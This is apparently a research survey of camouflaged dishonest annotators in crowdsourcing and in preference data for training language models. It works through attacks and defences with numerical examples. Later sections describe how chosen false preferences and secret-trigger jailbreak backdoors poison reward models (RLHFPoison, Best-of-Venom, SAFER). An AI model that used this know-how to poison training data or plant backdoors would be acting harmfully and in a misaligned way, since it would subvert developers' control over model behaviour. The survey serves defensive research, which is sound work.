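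The closest match to camouflage is in *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing* by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that compared 17 aggregators. The paper presents a defence for a platform that uses truth discovery. Honest workers add random noise to their readings to protect their privacy, but the noise also hides attackers. With the standard Laplace method at a strict privacy setting of ε = 0.1, a reading between 0 and 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 14, so a false reading of 10 would not stand out.

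The defender moves first by choosing a statistical test that removes workers whose data look more like an attacker's than an honest worker's. The attacker, who knows the test, the aggregator and some workers' original readings, then looks for the data that distort the results most without failing the test or losing too much reliability. The defender's search for a test and the attacker's search for data alternate until they converge.

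Zheng and colleagues report that on a data set of emotion scores, at ε = 0.1, their defence reduced the attack's gain by 182 with Laplace noise and by 95 with Gaussian noise. Both figures are on the paper's own scale of damage and can't be read as a share of wrong answers. Both players' problems are too hard to solve exactly, and the method finds only a local minimax point, so a very different attack might do more harm than the one the defence was optimised against.

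### Two misleading names

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Learning from Crowds*, train a classifier on crowdsourced labels and defend it against an attacker who makes small changes to its inputs, such as images, to cause mistakes. Their training method improved robustness to these changes by an average of 10.05% when the attacker knew the model and 11.34% when it did not. A later paper, *Misclassification-aware robust learning from multiple human labelers*, formulates the same kind of training as a min-max problem. Because the attacker alters the inputs in both papers, the results are not evidence of protection against dishonest workers.

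Minimax-entropy aggregation is a statistical method for inferring true answers from labels, and it does not model an adversary. For each possible set of true answers, it finds the most spread-out pattern of labelling that still matches certain totals in the data. It then chooses the answers for which that pattern is least spread out. The "max" and the "min" are these two steps of the estimate. A camouflaged attacker's labels are included in the totals in the same way as everyone else's.

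### Unknown goals, cheap accounts and finite budgets

A requester seldom knows what an attacker wants. This is most a problem for the payment games, because they predict behaviour from assumptions about what workers value. Zero-sum results are safer, since an attacker with a different aim can't do more damage than the worst case. In the audit game with 19 gold questions, an attacker who lies about one item in 100 has an 83% chance of passing. The expected damage is 0.83 items, well below the limit of 1.9. But this limit doesn't protect any particular item, and neither do the earlier guarantees on average error, the influence limiter or the adaptive forecaster.

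Cheap accounts undermine the audit game because an attacker with ten accounts working on different items can corrupt 19 items on average instead of 1.9, and the requester has to pay for gold questions for each account. Extra accounts do much less damage to the adaptive forecaster. The textbook theorem behind its guarantee also covers K experts, with ln K in place of ln 2. Over 1,000 rounds, the possible extra loss rises from about 37 with two experts to about 118 with 1,000, even if 999 of them are malicious. This guarantee requires learning the true outcome in every round. In a labelling job, the requester would therefore need a gold answer for every item, which would make the workers unnecessary.

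The influence limiter also handles many accounts with only a modest disadvantage to honest raters, but only up to a number n chosen in advance. The requester must therefore roughly estimate how many accounts an attacker can obtain.

A limited budget can deter attackers who want money. If an account costs $5 to set up and corrupts 1.9 items on average, the attack pays only when each corrupted item is worth more than about $2.65. An identity check that raised the cost of an account to $50 would raise that threshold to about $26.50 with no extra gold questions.

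## Defences proposed since 2020

Making accounts expensive deters only attackers who care about the expense, and the requester still has to aggregate the labels of those who pay. Since 2020, researchers have therefore also proposed aggregation methods intended to withstand some dishonest workers. Fang and colleagues published two in 2021, along with the attack the methods were meant to stop.

### An attack on numerical answers

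Fang and colleagues attacked CRH and the Gaussian truth model, which assumes that each worker's errors follow a bell curve with its own variance σ². The model estimates an item's value as

(μ₀/σ₀² + Σ x/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σ²).

The sums run over the item's labels x, and μ₀ and σ₀² describe the values the requester expects beforehand. A worker with a variance of 1 counts four times as much as one with a variance of 4. The model then re-estimates the variances from the new values and repeats the calculation.

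The attacker chooses some target items and tries to maximise the average squared distance between their estimates before and after the attack. As in the 2018 attacks, the search alternates between running the aggregator and adjusting the false values. Each adjustment is proportional to

2 × (the shift achieved so far) × (the account's share of the weight on the item),

so a false value keeps moving in the direction in which the estimate has already shifted. It stops at the lowest or highest honest value for that item, because anything beyond would look like an outlier.

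In one data set, 38 workers had scored the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten scores per text. With 10% malicious workers, the attack shifted CRH's estimates for 60 target texts by an average squared distance of 93.69, or typically about 9.7 points. Zheng and colleagues had found average errors of 12 to 14 points on emotion scores from honest workers, so the typical shift was smaller than the usual error. Some of the shifts may have been towards the truth, since Fang and colleagues measured them from the earlier estimates.

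The attacker needed very few labels to do this. With 10% malicious workers, the attacker added four accounts, and each target received one false score and ten honest ones. To move a plain mean of those eleven scores by 9.7 points, the false score would have to be about 106 points from the honest mean. CRH therefore probably gave the malicious accounts much more than average weight. In a test with 20% malicious workers, they did receive higher weights than the honest workers.

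Fang and colleagues attribute this to attackers camouflaging themselves on targets whose estimates they have little chance of moving. The limit on false values should help too, because if the honest scores on a text range from 40 to 50, even the most extreme false score allowed is close to the estimate.

CRH's formula may also favour these accounts because it adds up a worker's squared distances without dividing by the number of labels. The malicious accounts labelled only the target texts, about 15 each, while the honest workers averaged 184 texts. If the false scores were twice as far from the estimates as honest ones, the formula would give each malicious account a weight of 4.79 and each honest worker 3.67. Dividing by the number of labels would change these weights to 2.60 and 3.99. Having few labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian model roughly makes this division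 and still rated the malicious accounts as more reliable.

An attacker who sees only some of the honest values on the targets can resample them many times and average the resulting estimates. This attack did more damage as the share of honest values the attacker could see rose from 30% to 100%, and it beat simpler attacks in most cases.

### Taking the median of groups

The first defence by Fang and colleagues, Median-of-Weighted-Average, changes how CRH estimates an item's value:

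1. Sort the item's labels from lowest to highest and split them into groups.
2. Calculate the weighted mean of each group.
3. Take the median of those means.

The requester then updates the workers' weights as CRH does and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

For example, seven honest workers rate an item 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 70, and two attackers both rate it 70. Each attacker has three times the weight of an honest worker. The honest mean is 32.9, and the attackers raise the weighted mean to 50. Sorting the labels and splitting them into three equal groups gives (10, 20, 25), (30, 35, 40) and (70, 70, 70). The median of the group means is 35.

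Attackers who know the rule could aim for the middle group instead of the top of the range. With the same weights, no pair of false values could raise the estimate above 37, because the honest labels on either side limit which values can fall in the middle group. This calculation covers only one item and assumes honest labels outnumber false ones.

On yes/no items, the rule comes close to majority voting. The earlier example had four honest votes for the truth, one honest mistake and one attacker. With three groups of two, two groups favour the true answer and one favours the false answer, so the true answer wins. The rule also limits the influence of genuine experts, because their extra weight counts only within their own group. Fang and colleagues tested the rule only on numerical data.

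### Removing the most influential workers

The other defence, Maximize Influence of Estimation, removes workers before running CRH. It measures a worker's influence by recalculating every estimate without that worker, adding up the squared changes and dividing by the number of items the worker labelled. The requester must know how many attackers there are, and removes that many workers, starting with the most influential.

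This selection achieves the greatest possible influence for a group of that size, because Fang and colleagues define a group's influence as the sum of its members' individual influences. They prove only that it achieves at least 63% of that maximum. The definition is the weak point because it can miss items that the group corrupts. If three accounts outvote the honest workers on a yes/no item and two would have been enough, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so the item adds nothing to their measured influence.

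Dividing by the number of items also makes camouflage effective. An account that labels 15 items and shifts each estimate by 10 points has an influence of 100. An attacker who labels 184 items, repeats the current estimate on 183 and shifts one by 10 points has an influence of about 0.54. An honest worker whose removal moves each estimate by one point has an influence of 1, so the requester would remove that worker before the attacker.

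Both defences reduced the attacks' effect on all three data sets. Removal worked better than the median, but it had the advantage of using the known number of attackers. Fang and colleagues give a number for only one error with a defence in place, that of the median rule on temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers. The error was 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees after taking the square root. Without a defence, it was at most 60, the top of the graph's scale, or 7.7 degrees after taking the square root.

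The experiments don't show how much harm either defence does when there is no attack, because Fang and colleagues tested only malicious shares from 5% to 30%. If a requester set the removal method to expect 10% attackers and the crowd was honest, the method would discard a tenth of the honest workers. Fang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know the defence. Their attackers either gave the highest honest value for every item or designed their labels to attack CRH or the Gaussian model.

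Huang, Pan and Gong (2019), in *Robust Truth Discovery Against Data Poisoning in Mobile Crowdsensing*, had already tested a filter that compares workers in pairs to estimate the bias and variance of each worker's errors, then removes anyone whose squared bias plus variance exceeds a threshold. They used temperatures for 30 cities from 16 weather websites and added up to four attackers. With no attackers, the filter made the truth discovery method CRH slightly more accurate, because some of the honest websites reported inaccurate temperatures.

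With 20% malicious workers, thresholds from 3 to 20 worked better than plain CRH. A lower threshold removed so many good websites that the results were worse than with no defence, while a threshold of 50 removed nobody. At a threshold of 5, an account that is exactly right about 29 cities could be wrong by 12 degrees about the thirtieth without being removed, since 12²/30 is 4.8. The method also assumes that errors are independent, so accounts that copy one another appear more precise than they are.

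### Reliability from a table of agreements

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) protects the estimates of honest workers' reliability, rather than looking for bad labels as filters do. It starts from how often each pair of workers agrees.

For yes/no items, a worker's skill is defined as 2p − 1, where p is the worker's accuracy. If two workers err independently, twice their rate of agreement, minus 1, equals the product of their skills. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the three pairs have products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the first worker and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of that worker's skill. A table of such products is a rank-one matrix because every entry is the product of two skills from a single list.

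An adversary's row and column can contain any values. For each worker, the M-MSR algorithm calculates one skill estimate per partner by dividing the pair's entry by the partner's current skill. It discards up to F of the highest and F of the lowest estimates and averages the rest. In the example, the entries for the two honest partners both give the first worker a skill of 0.8. If an adversary's entry gives 2.0, discarding the highest and lowest estimates still leaves 0.8. M-MSR then identifies the negative skills and takes a log-odds vote.

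The theorem covers a network that links two workers if the requester knows how often they agree. (Strictly, it links the rows and columns of the table.) When no worker is linked to more than F adversaries, M-MSR recovers all the honest workers' skills if and only if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups in the network, at least one has a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside that group. Up to F of those links may lead to adversaries and the filter may discard others, but some outside information always gets through and brings the estimates closer together.

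If the requester assigns items at random, the method can tolerate a share of adversaries of about

1 / (2 ln ln n)

among n workers. This falls very slowly as the crowd grows, and is still 16% for ten billion people. The result is asymptotic, however, and assumes exact agreement rates between honest workers. A real pair may share only 20 items, in which case chance alone typically moves their entry in the table by about 0.2. M-MSR tolerates a smaller share of adversaries than the method of Kleindessner and Awasthi, but does not require workers to label most of the items.

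### Good results from reversed lies

Ma and Olshevsky's simulations mostly used 60 honest workers and 20 adversaries. Each honest worker labelled about 4% of the items and each adversary 40%, so the adversaries supplied about 77% of all labels. The adversaries were right 30% of the time and worked in groups whose members gave identical answers. Most of the other methods mislabelled more than 60% of the items, while M-MSR usually mislabelled less than 20%.

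Ma and Olshevsky also added adversaries to 17 real data sets, and M-MSR was the best method on 16 of them. The exception was a set of emotion ratings on which the honest workers were wrong slightly more than half the time. On five large data sets, M-MSR's error stayed near 10% until about half the workers were adversaries.

That 10% matches the share of items on which the added adversaries, who all gave the same answers, were right. M-MSR gave them negative skills and reversed their answers, so it was wrong only on the items they had answered correctly. The attackers had become the requester's main source of information, but they also determined which answers came out wrong. An attacker who answered correctly only on the targets would have corrupted exactly those items.

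M-MSR gives adversaries positive skills when their accuracy is above 50%. A camouflaged attacker who is right on 95% of the items has a skill of 0.9, agrees with honest workers about as often as a real expert would, and receives an expert's weight. Ma and Olshevsky varied the adversaries' accuracy up to 100%, but they measured the error over all items, which a few false answers on chosen items would hardly change.

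M-MSR has an advantage over Dawid-Skene and CRH because it does not count successful lies as correct answers. In the earlier loop with five honest workers, counting them as correct flipped all five targets. If M-MSR recovered the honest workers' accuracies of 0.7, it would estimate the attacker's accuracy at about 0.925, for a weight of 2.51. The target on which the honest workers were unanimous would keep its correct label. On the four targets with one honest mistake, the correct label would win by only 3.39 to 3.36, and a second honest mistake on any of these would reverse its result.

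M-MSR was not the most accurate method on some of the real data sets when no adversaries were added. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a requester who expects many very active liars, but it defends poorly against a few careful accounts.

Tahmasebian also used matrix methods in EdgeInfer, a defence from the 2021 dissertation. It uses matrix factorisation to add data for "boundary" tasks, presumably those with nearly tied votes, before inferring the answers. The extra labels could make close items harder to overturn, but they are predictions rather than independent evidence, and a camouflaged account's honest record would influence them.

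### Accounts that make the same mistakes

Camouflaged accounts that attack the same target have to give the same false answer, so a requester could look for pairs that are wrong together unusually often. The Sybil defence of Yuan and colleagues instead looks for pairs that agree often.

Suppose all workers label the same 100 yes/no items and honest workers are 90% accurate. Two honest workers will both mislabel about one item, while two attackers who lie about the same five targets will both mislabel at least five. An honest pair shares five or more errors only about 0.3% of the time, but a crowd of 176 workers contains 15,400 pairs, so around 50 honest pairs would look just as suspicious. Difficult items would increase that number, because honest workers tend to make the same mistakes on them.

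In most jobs, pairs of workers also share too few items. The 176 workers in the product-pair data each labelled an average of 142 of the 8,315 items. If the items had been assigned at random, two workers would have had only two or three in common. The requester needs to know which shared answers are mistakes, and the aggregator's output won't show this once an attack has succeeded. Comparing the answers with the unweighted majority or with gold questions would help.

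A detector that looks for accounts making the same errors cannot find an attacker with only one account, but it can make coordinated attacks harder. In Ma and Olshevsky's simulations, adversaries did the most damage when they gave identical answers, so forcing them to give different answers would weaken them.

### A separate record for each topic

A requester can also prevent a worker's good record on one topic from adding weight to their answers on another. Suppose an attacker has labelled 100 items, including ten about the target's brand, and has lied only about the target. Of the five honest workers who label the target, four choose the true answer and one makes a mistake. The honest workers have been right on 70% of all items and on seven of the ten about the brand.

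With the Bayesian weight from the earlier section and both its settings at 1, the two kinds of record give the following weights.

| Record used | Attacker | Each honest worker | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 3.91 | 0.83 | 4.74 | 3.31 |
| The ten brand items | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.77 |

The separate record protects the target item, partly because nobody can earn a very high weight from ten items. But the table counts the attacker's false answer as a mistake, as would happen if the aggregator started from majority answers. If the aggregator had already accepted the false answer, the attacker would be scored as correct on all ten items and have a weight of 2.40, and the false answer would win by 3.09 to 2.77.

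The topics also have to separate the attacker's target from the items the attacker answers honestly. If the requester's topic is "electronics" and the attacker wants to corrupt answers about one brand of phone, honest answers about other phones, cameras and laptops will increase the weight of the attacker's answers about that brand. Narrower topics, however, leave less evidence of each worker's reliability, including that of the real experts.

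### Taking away the choice of items

Random assignment makes it difficult for an attacker to reach a particular item. If the average worker labels 142 of 8,315 product pairs at random, one account has a 1.7% chance of receiving a chosen pair. An attacker would need 174 such accounts for a 95% chance that at least one receives it. If workers can refuse items and ask for others, an attacker can keep asking until the target appears, but this would take about 4,200 items on average, and a requester could easily notice that many refusals.

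Random assignment hinders an attacker less if they will accept any of 100 targets, because they can expect to receive one or two of them. It hinders an attacker who only wants to cause errors even less, and the 2018 disguised attack on the smile labels worked despite it.

Random assignment works best with a limit on the number of items per account. When the adversaries in Ma and Olshevsky's simulations each labelled about 5% of the items, roughly as many as the honest workers, almost every method got fewer than half the answers wrong. When they each labelled 10%, they again defeated most of the methods.

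Ma and Olshevsky note that requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk can specify who labels what, while users of review sites such as Yelp choose what to rate. They suggest that such sites could recommend items to rate, which would add some random links between users and items. However, assigning items prevents honest workers from choosing the ones they know most about.

### How the defences compare

The last column of the table assumes an attacker who has one account, answers most items correctly and wants to change one particular answer.

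| Defence | Main assumption | Attack tested | Cost without an attack | One patient account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of groups | Most labels on each item are honest | Highest values; attacks prepared for CRH or the Gaussian model | Not measured; limits experts | Can move the answer only a little |
| Removal by influence | The number of attackers is known | The same attacks | Not measured; removes honest workers if the number is too high | Probably stays |
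| Bias and variance filter | Errors are independent and the threshold is right | Attack prepared for CRH | Slight gain on the weather data | Stays if its average error is small |
| M-MSR | Few adversaries among each worker's partners | Colluders, mostly right 10% or 30% of the time | Not always the most accurate | Earns an expert's weight |
| Shared errors | Pairs have many items in common | Calculation only | Honest pairs look suspicious | Escapes |
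| Record per topic | Topics match the attacker's targets | Calculation only | Less evidence about each worker | Loses weight if the first vote goes against it |
| Random assignment | Accounts are limited and workers cannot pick items | The 2018 disguised attack | Workers cannot choose what they know best | Seldom receives the target |

None of these tests used an attack tailored to the defence being tested. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues went further with their privacy-noise defence by searching for the attack and the defence in turn.

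Random assignment with equal votes is the simplest protection against a single account that builds a good record before attacking. Suppose each product pair has three labels and honest workers are 90% accurate. The attacker has a 1.7% chance of being assigned the target pair. The false answer then wins only if at least one of the other two workers makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time, so the attack succeeds about three times in a thousand. A majority vote of three honest workers would get the same pair wrong 28 times in a thousand.

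## Disguised annotators in preference data for reward models

A requester who has products labeled wants the labels themselves, but a company that trains a language model on human preferences uses labels to teach the model what people like in general. A false label therefore affects what the model learns, including how it responds to prompts that no annotator has seen.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the company then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

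Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The loss for a comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss, and each label moves them in proportion to 1 − P. Suppose A's score is 2 points higher than B's, so the model gives A an 88% chance of winning. The value of 1 − P is then 0.12 for a label that favors A and 0.88 for one that favors B. A false label on a clear case like this one therefore moves the scores more than seven times as much as an honest label.

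Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. A response's score then measures how much more probable training has made that response.

### Choosing, filtering and weighting

A requester can use reliability estimates to choose the winner when several annotators label the same comparison, or to remove unreliable annotators. They can also weight each comparison's loss so that doubtful labels have less effect on training.

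Filtering workers by agreement dates back at least to the first well-known RLHF systems. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022, while Bai and colleagues did not. Weighting individual annotators still seems to be mostly a research proposal. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes a plain average of the annotators' feedback as current practice.

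Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the results substantially even when nobody is malicious. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter removed a point of view as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

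A consistency filter also increases the influence of anyone who passes it. If one attacker works alongside ten honest annotators and the filter removes five of the honest ones, the attacker's share of the votes rises from 9% to 17%.

A requester could instead filter within each comparison, for example by collecting five scores and keeping the three that are closest together. This removes a single careless score but can help colluding attackers. Suppose three honest annotators rate A's advantage over B as 3, 1 and −1, and two attackers each give −2. The mean of all five scores is −0.2, almost a tie. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, and their mean of about −1.7 clearly favors B.

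### Dawid-Skene for preferences

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines choosing the winner with weighting the loss. Its method, RGPO, starts with a version of Dawid-Skene that has three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

1. For each annotator, RGPO estimates the probability of every label given every possible true preference, using the same alternating steps as Dawid-Skene.
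2. It chooses the most probable true preference for each comparison and discards the ties.
3. It gives each annotator a reliability score q, the average probability of a correct label over the three possible truths.
4. It adds up the q's behind A and behind B and measures how one-sided the result is. The measure s is 1 minus the entropy of the split, so it is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the two sides are equal.
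5. It multiplies the comparison's DPO loss by (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, where λ sets how sharply the weights differ.

With λ at 1, the multiplier is 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.5 for an evenly split one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They trained two language models with three versions of preference optimization, and RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores on standard tests. Many of the gains were small, but one model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 73% to 80%. RGPO also classified far more comparisons as ties (29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally), so part of the benefit may come from discarding unclear cases.

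The paper mentions that some annotators may provide adversarial labels, but its main experiments add no malicious annotators. The formulas still allow a rough calculation of what such an annotator could do.

The average q on MultiPref was about 0.65. Suppose two honest annotators with this reliability choose A, and an attacker with a q of 0.95 chooses B. If each annotator's errors are spread evenly and the three outcomes are equally likely beforehand, RGPO gives B a probability of 72% and trains the model towards it. The second stage only partly limits the damage. The two honest annotators together outweigh the attacker there, by 1.30 to 0.95, but this only weakens the training towards B. The multiplier is 0.51, so the false preference still trains the model 58% as strongly as a unanimous one would.

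The attacker fails if a third honest annotator also chooses A. A q of 0.95 would also be hard to reach, since most of the annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.8, an attacker could outvote one honest annotator but not two.

HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues grouped labels by their position in the list instead, with all the first labels in one group, all the second labels in another, and so on. If an attacker's labels are scattered across these groups, the attacker can't build a personal record, and the requester can't identify the attacker from the estimates.

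### One attacker on one topic

Annotators can compete with one another even when they label different comparisons. A reward model fits all their labels at once, so labels on similar comparisons affect the same scores.

Suppose ten annotators label equal numbers of comparisons about one product, with one label per comparison. Each comparison sets a response that recommends the product against a neutral one. Nine annotators are honest and have an accuracy of 0.7 over the whole job. The attacker has a record of 0.95, earned on other topics, and always chooses the recommendation. If the requester multiplies each loss by the annotator's log-odds weight, each honest annotator counts 0.85 and the attacker counts 2.94. The attacker then has

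2.94 / (9 × 0.85 + 2.94) = 28%

of the weight on this topic, instead of 10%.

If the reward model learns a single preference for the whole topic, its fitted probability equals the weighted share of the labels. The next table assumes honest annotators choose the neutral response 65% of the time.

| Weight on each loss | Attacker's share | Fitted probability that the neutral response wins |
|---|---|---|
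| Equal | 10% | 58% |
| Estimated accuracy | 13% | 56% |
| Log-odds | 28% | 47% |

Under log-odds weights, the recommendation gets the higher score, and training would push the language model towards it. If the honest annotators had chosen the neutral response more than about 69% of the time, the neutral response would have kept the higher score. Weights equal to estimated accuracy give the attacker only slightly more influence than equal weights do.

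Honest annotators are also noisy, so a clean record stands out. In conversations from PRISM, another preference data set, Ghafouri and colleagues found that when annotators rated nearly the same item twice, their scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### When each comparison has one label

Preference data often have very few labels per comparison. According to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Bai and colleagues got good results with a single annotator for each prompt. A camouflaged attacker then has no other annotators to outvote on the target item, so a false label enters the training data unless the requester filters out the annotator or gives the label a low weight.

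Without repeated labels, the requester has to judge annotators by something other than their agreement with each other on the same item. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the model under training. It estimates the probability w that each label is correct, trains on the label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w, and sets each annotator's reliability η to the average w of their labels. If the model currently gives the annotator's choice a probability p, Bayes' theorem gives

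w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)).

Suppose the model gives a false choice a probability p of 30%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.7, w is exactly 0.5, so training treats the label as uninformative. If the reliability is 0.95, w is 0.89, and training treats the lie as probably true. As the model learns from the lie, p rises, which raises w and then the attacker's reliability. The same feedback rewarded successful lies under Dawid-Skene, but here the model also applies what it has learned to other prompts.

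*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) avoids this problem by weighting each comparison rather than each annotator, so a good record does not give an annotator's labels more weight. A label that matches the model's prediction keeps a weight of 1. If the prediction strongly contradicts the label, the weight falls and can reach 0, at which point the method trains on the reversed label.

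In their experiments, 10% to 30% of the labels were flipped, and the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share grew. But they also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Even a requester who knows the true probability that A beats B cannot reliably tell from one label whether it was flipped. If honest and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is 10% when that probability is 90% and 40% when it is 60%, so an annotator who lies only on close comparisons is very hard to catch.

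The method also requires the first fit to the uncorrected labels to be roughly correct. If an attacker supplies most of the labels on a narrow topic, the first fit could match the attacker's labels, and the honest labels would then look flipped.

The biggest difference from crowdsourcing is that honest labels on similar comparisons can protect a target that has no honest label of its own. A topic with few honest labels has little protection, and some attackers create such a topic by adding a secret trigger to the prompts they poison, as in the 2023 paper on jailbreak backdoors. Honest annotators would rarely see that trigger, so almost none of their labels would counteract the poisoned ones.

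### How few false preferences are enough

The early attacks showed that false preferences can change a model in a chosen way without making it obviously worse. *RLHFPoison* (2023) searches a preference data set for the labels most useful to flip, and demonstrates the attack by making a language model write longer answers while harming its general behaviour as little as possible. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) adds comparisons that favour mentioning a chosen entity in a positive or negative light. The poisoned reward models were about as accurate as clean ones on clean preference data, so a requester who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

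*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers an attacker who adapts while a model learns from a stream of data. The paper applies its robustness certification method to a simple reward model trained on helpfulness scores, because feedback often comes from ordinary users, some of whom may be hostile.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which labels are flipped. They trained small reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They broke down one model's internal activity into features and found 32 related to safety. They used these features to find the comparisons that taught the most about safety, and flipped those labels. The table gives the retrained models' scores on the safety and chat parts of a standard test for reward models.

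| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5%, selected | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, selected | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 510 well-chosen labels more than doubled the smaller model's error rate on safety, from 7.7% to 16.9%. Random flips made almost no difference to safety even at 5%. (The 1B model's safety score actually rose by about a point with 0.5% random flips, so differences of that size are probably noise.)

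These results support the idea that a few chosen false labels can do more harm than many random ones, which makes camouflage worthwhile. But the attacker in the experiment could choose from the whole data set, while an annotator can flip only the comparisons they receive. Accounts that supply 5% of the labels on randomly assigned comparisons would receive about 5,100 of them, including only about 26 of the 510 most useful to flip. They could still flip the most useful tenth of their own comparisons, also 510 labels, but this would probably do less harm than the flips in the experiment. The accounts would label the other 90% honestly, which could easily make them look better than the average annotator.

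Shi and colleagues also tested only the reward models. They did not train a language model on the poisoned scores, and they did not weight or filter the annotators.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

Annotators who aren't outside attackers can also have a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who each want the final model to suit their own tastes.

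In one of their examples, two annotators each value a different quality in a response, and the system picks the response with the highest total value. Response a has 1/2 of each quality. Response b has 3/4 of the quality the first annotator likes and none of the other. With honest reports, a wins 1 to 3/4. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the other quality as much as the second annotator likes it, the total for a drops to 1/2 and b wins. The first annotator's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

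Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that if a method ensures no annotator can ever gain by lying, its worst-case result with k annotators is at most 1/k as good as the best possible.

Their compromise estimates a separate reward function for each annotator and takes the median of each coefficient, with some caution for uncertainty. Under their assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons. The median also limits how far one extreme annotator can move the result, much as the median of groups does for numerical labels. The method gives no annotator extra weight for a good record, so an attacker gains little by building one. But the theory covers only rewards that are linear in known features of a response, and every annotator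 has to label enough comparisons to reveal their preferences about all of those features.

Hao and Duan do use weights. In their system, annotators report how probable it is that A is better, and the system later learns from customers which response really was. After each round, it multiplies an annotator's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error of the reports).

As with the influence limiter, honest reporting is the best way to gain weight, but a camouflaged attacker wants that weight in order to corrupt chosen items. With five annotators, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. Suppose an honest annotator reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time. An equally skilled attacker does the same, except on one chosen comparison per round, where they report complete certainty in the wrong response. After 100 rounds, the attacker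 still has about 81% of the honest annotator's weight.

The system also needs the customers' verdict on every comparison, which requesters don't have for most preference data. Customers may disagree with each other as much as the annotators do.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, is a deployed system similar to these schemes. Users write notes and other users rate them. The algorithm favours notes that people with usually opposing views both find helpful, and it takes into account how well a rater's past ratings matched the final verdicts on notes. The raters collectively determine those verdicts, so the system has the same circularity as truth inference. Someone could build a record by rating uncontroversial notes honestly, then rate notes dishonestly on a few posts that matter to them.

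Requiring support from both sides makes it harder to promote a false note, because the attacker needs credible accounts in both camps. It does less to protect a true note from suppression, since an attacker may only have to reduce its support in one camp. This argument is based on the system's design and can't be used to estimate how many accounts such an attack would take.

### The closest thing to a direct test

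Crowdsourcing experiments show that disguised workers can earn high reliability weights, and poisoning experiments show that a few chosen preferences can damage a reward model. Nobody appears to have tested the two together, with annotators who label most comparisons honestly but lie on chosen ones, against a reliability-weighted method for training a language model. The claim that camouflage works against such a method is therefore an inference.

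*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, comes closest to studying disguised annotators. Its method learns one shared reward function and a separate trust value for each annotator. The trust value multiplies the difference between two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a negative value reverses the annotator's labels. In one simulation, three reliable annotators and one partial adversary each labelled a separate set of 256 comparisons. The adversary answered against the truth on a random 25% or 50% of its comparisons and behaved like a reliable annotator on the rest.

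Over 200 runs, the adversary's trust ended near zero or mildly positive, and the learned reward always pointed in the right direction. That is a good result against random lies, but Hosseini and colleagues counted a reward as correct if its overall correlation with the truth was above 0.5. A reward function could easily meet that standard while being wrong about a few chosen cases.

An annotator who lies on only 5% of comparisons would probably earn much more trust than one who lies on 25%. If each lie cancels an honest answer, the 5% liar keeps 90% of a reliable annotator's net agreement with the truth, and the 25% liar keeps half. The method does cap each annotator's influence, because it divides every trust value by the largest one and compresses high values so that reliable annotators count about equally. A fully trusted attacker among nine fully trusted honest annotators would have 10%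 of the influence on the earlier product topic, compared with 28% under log-odds weights.

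## Language models as predictors of what other annotators will answer

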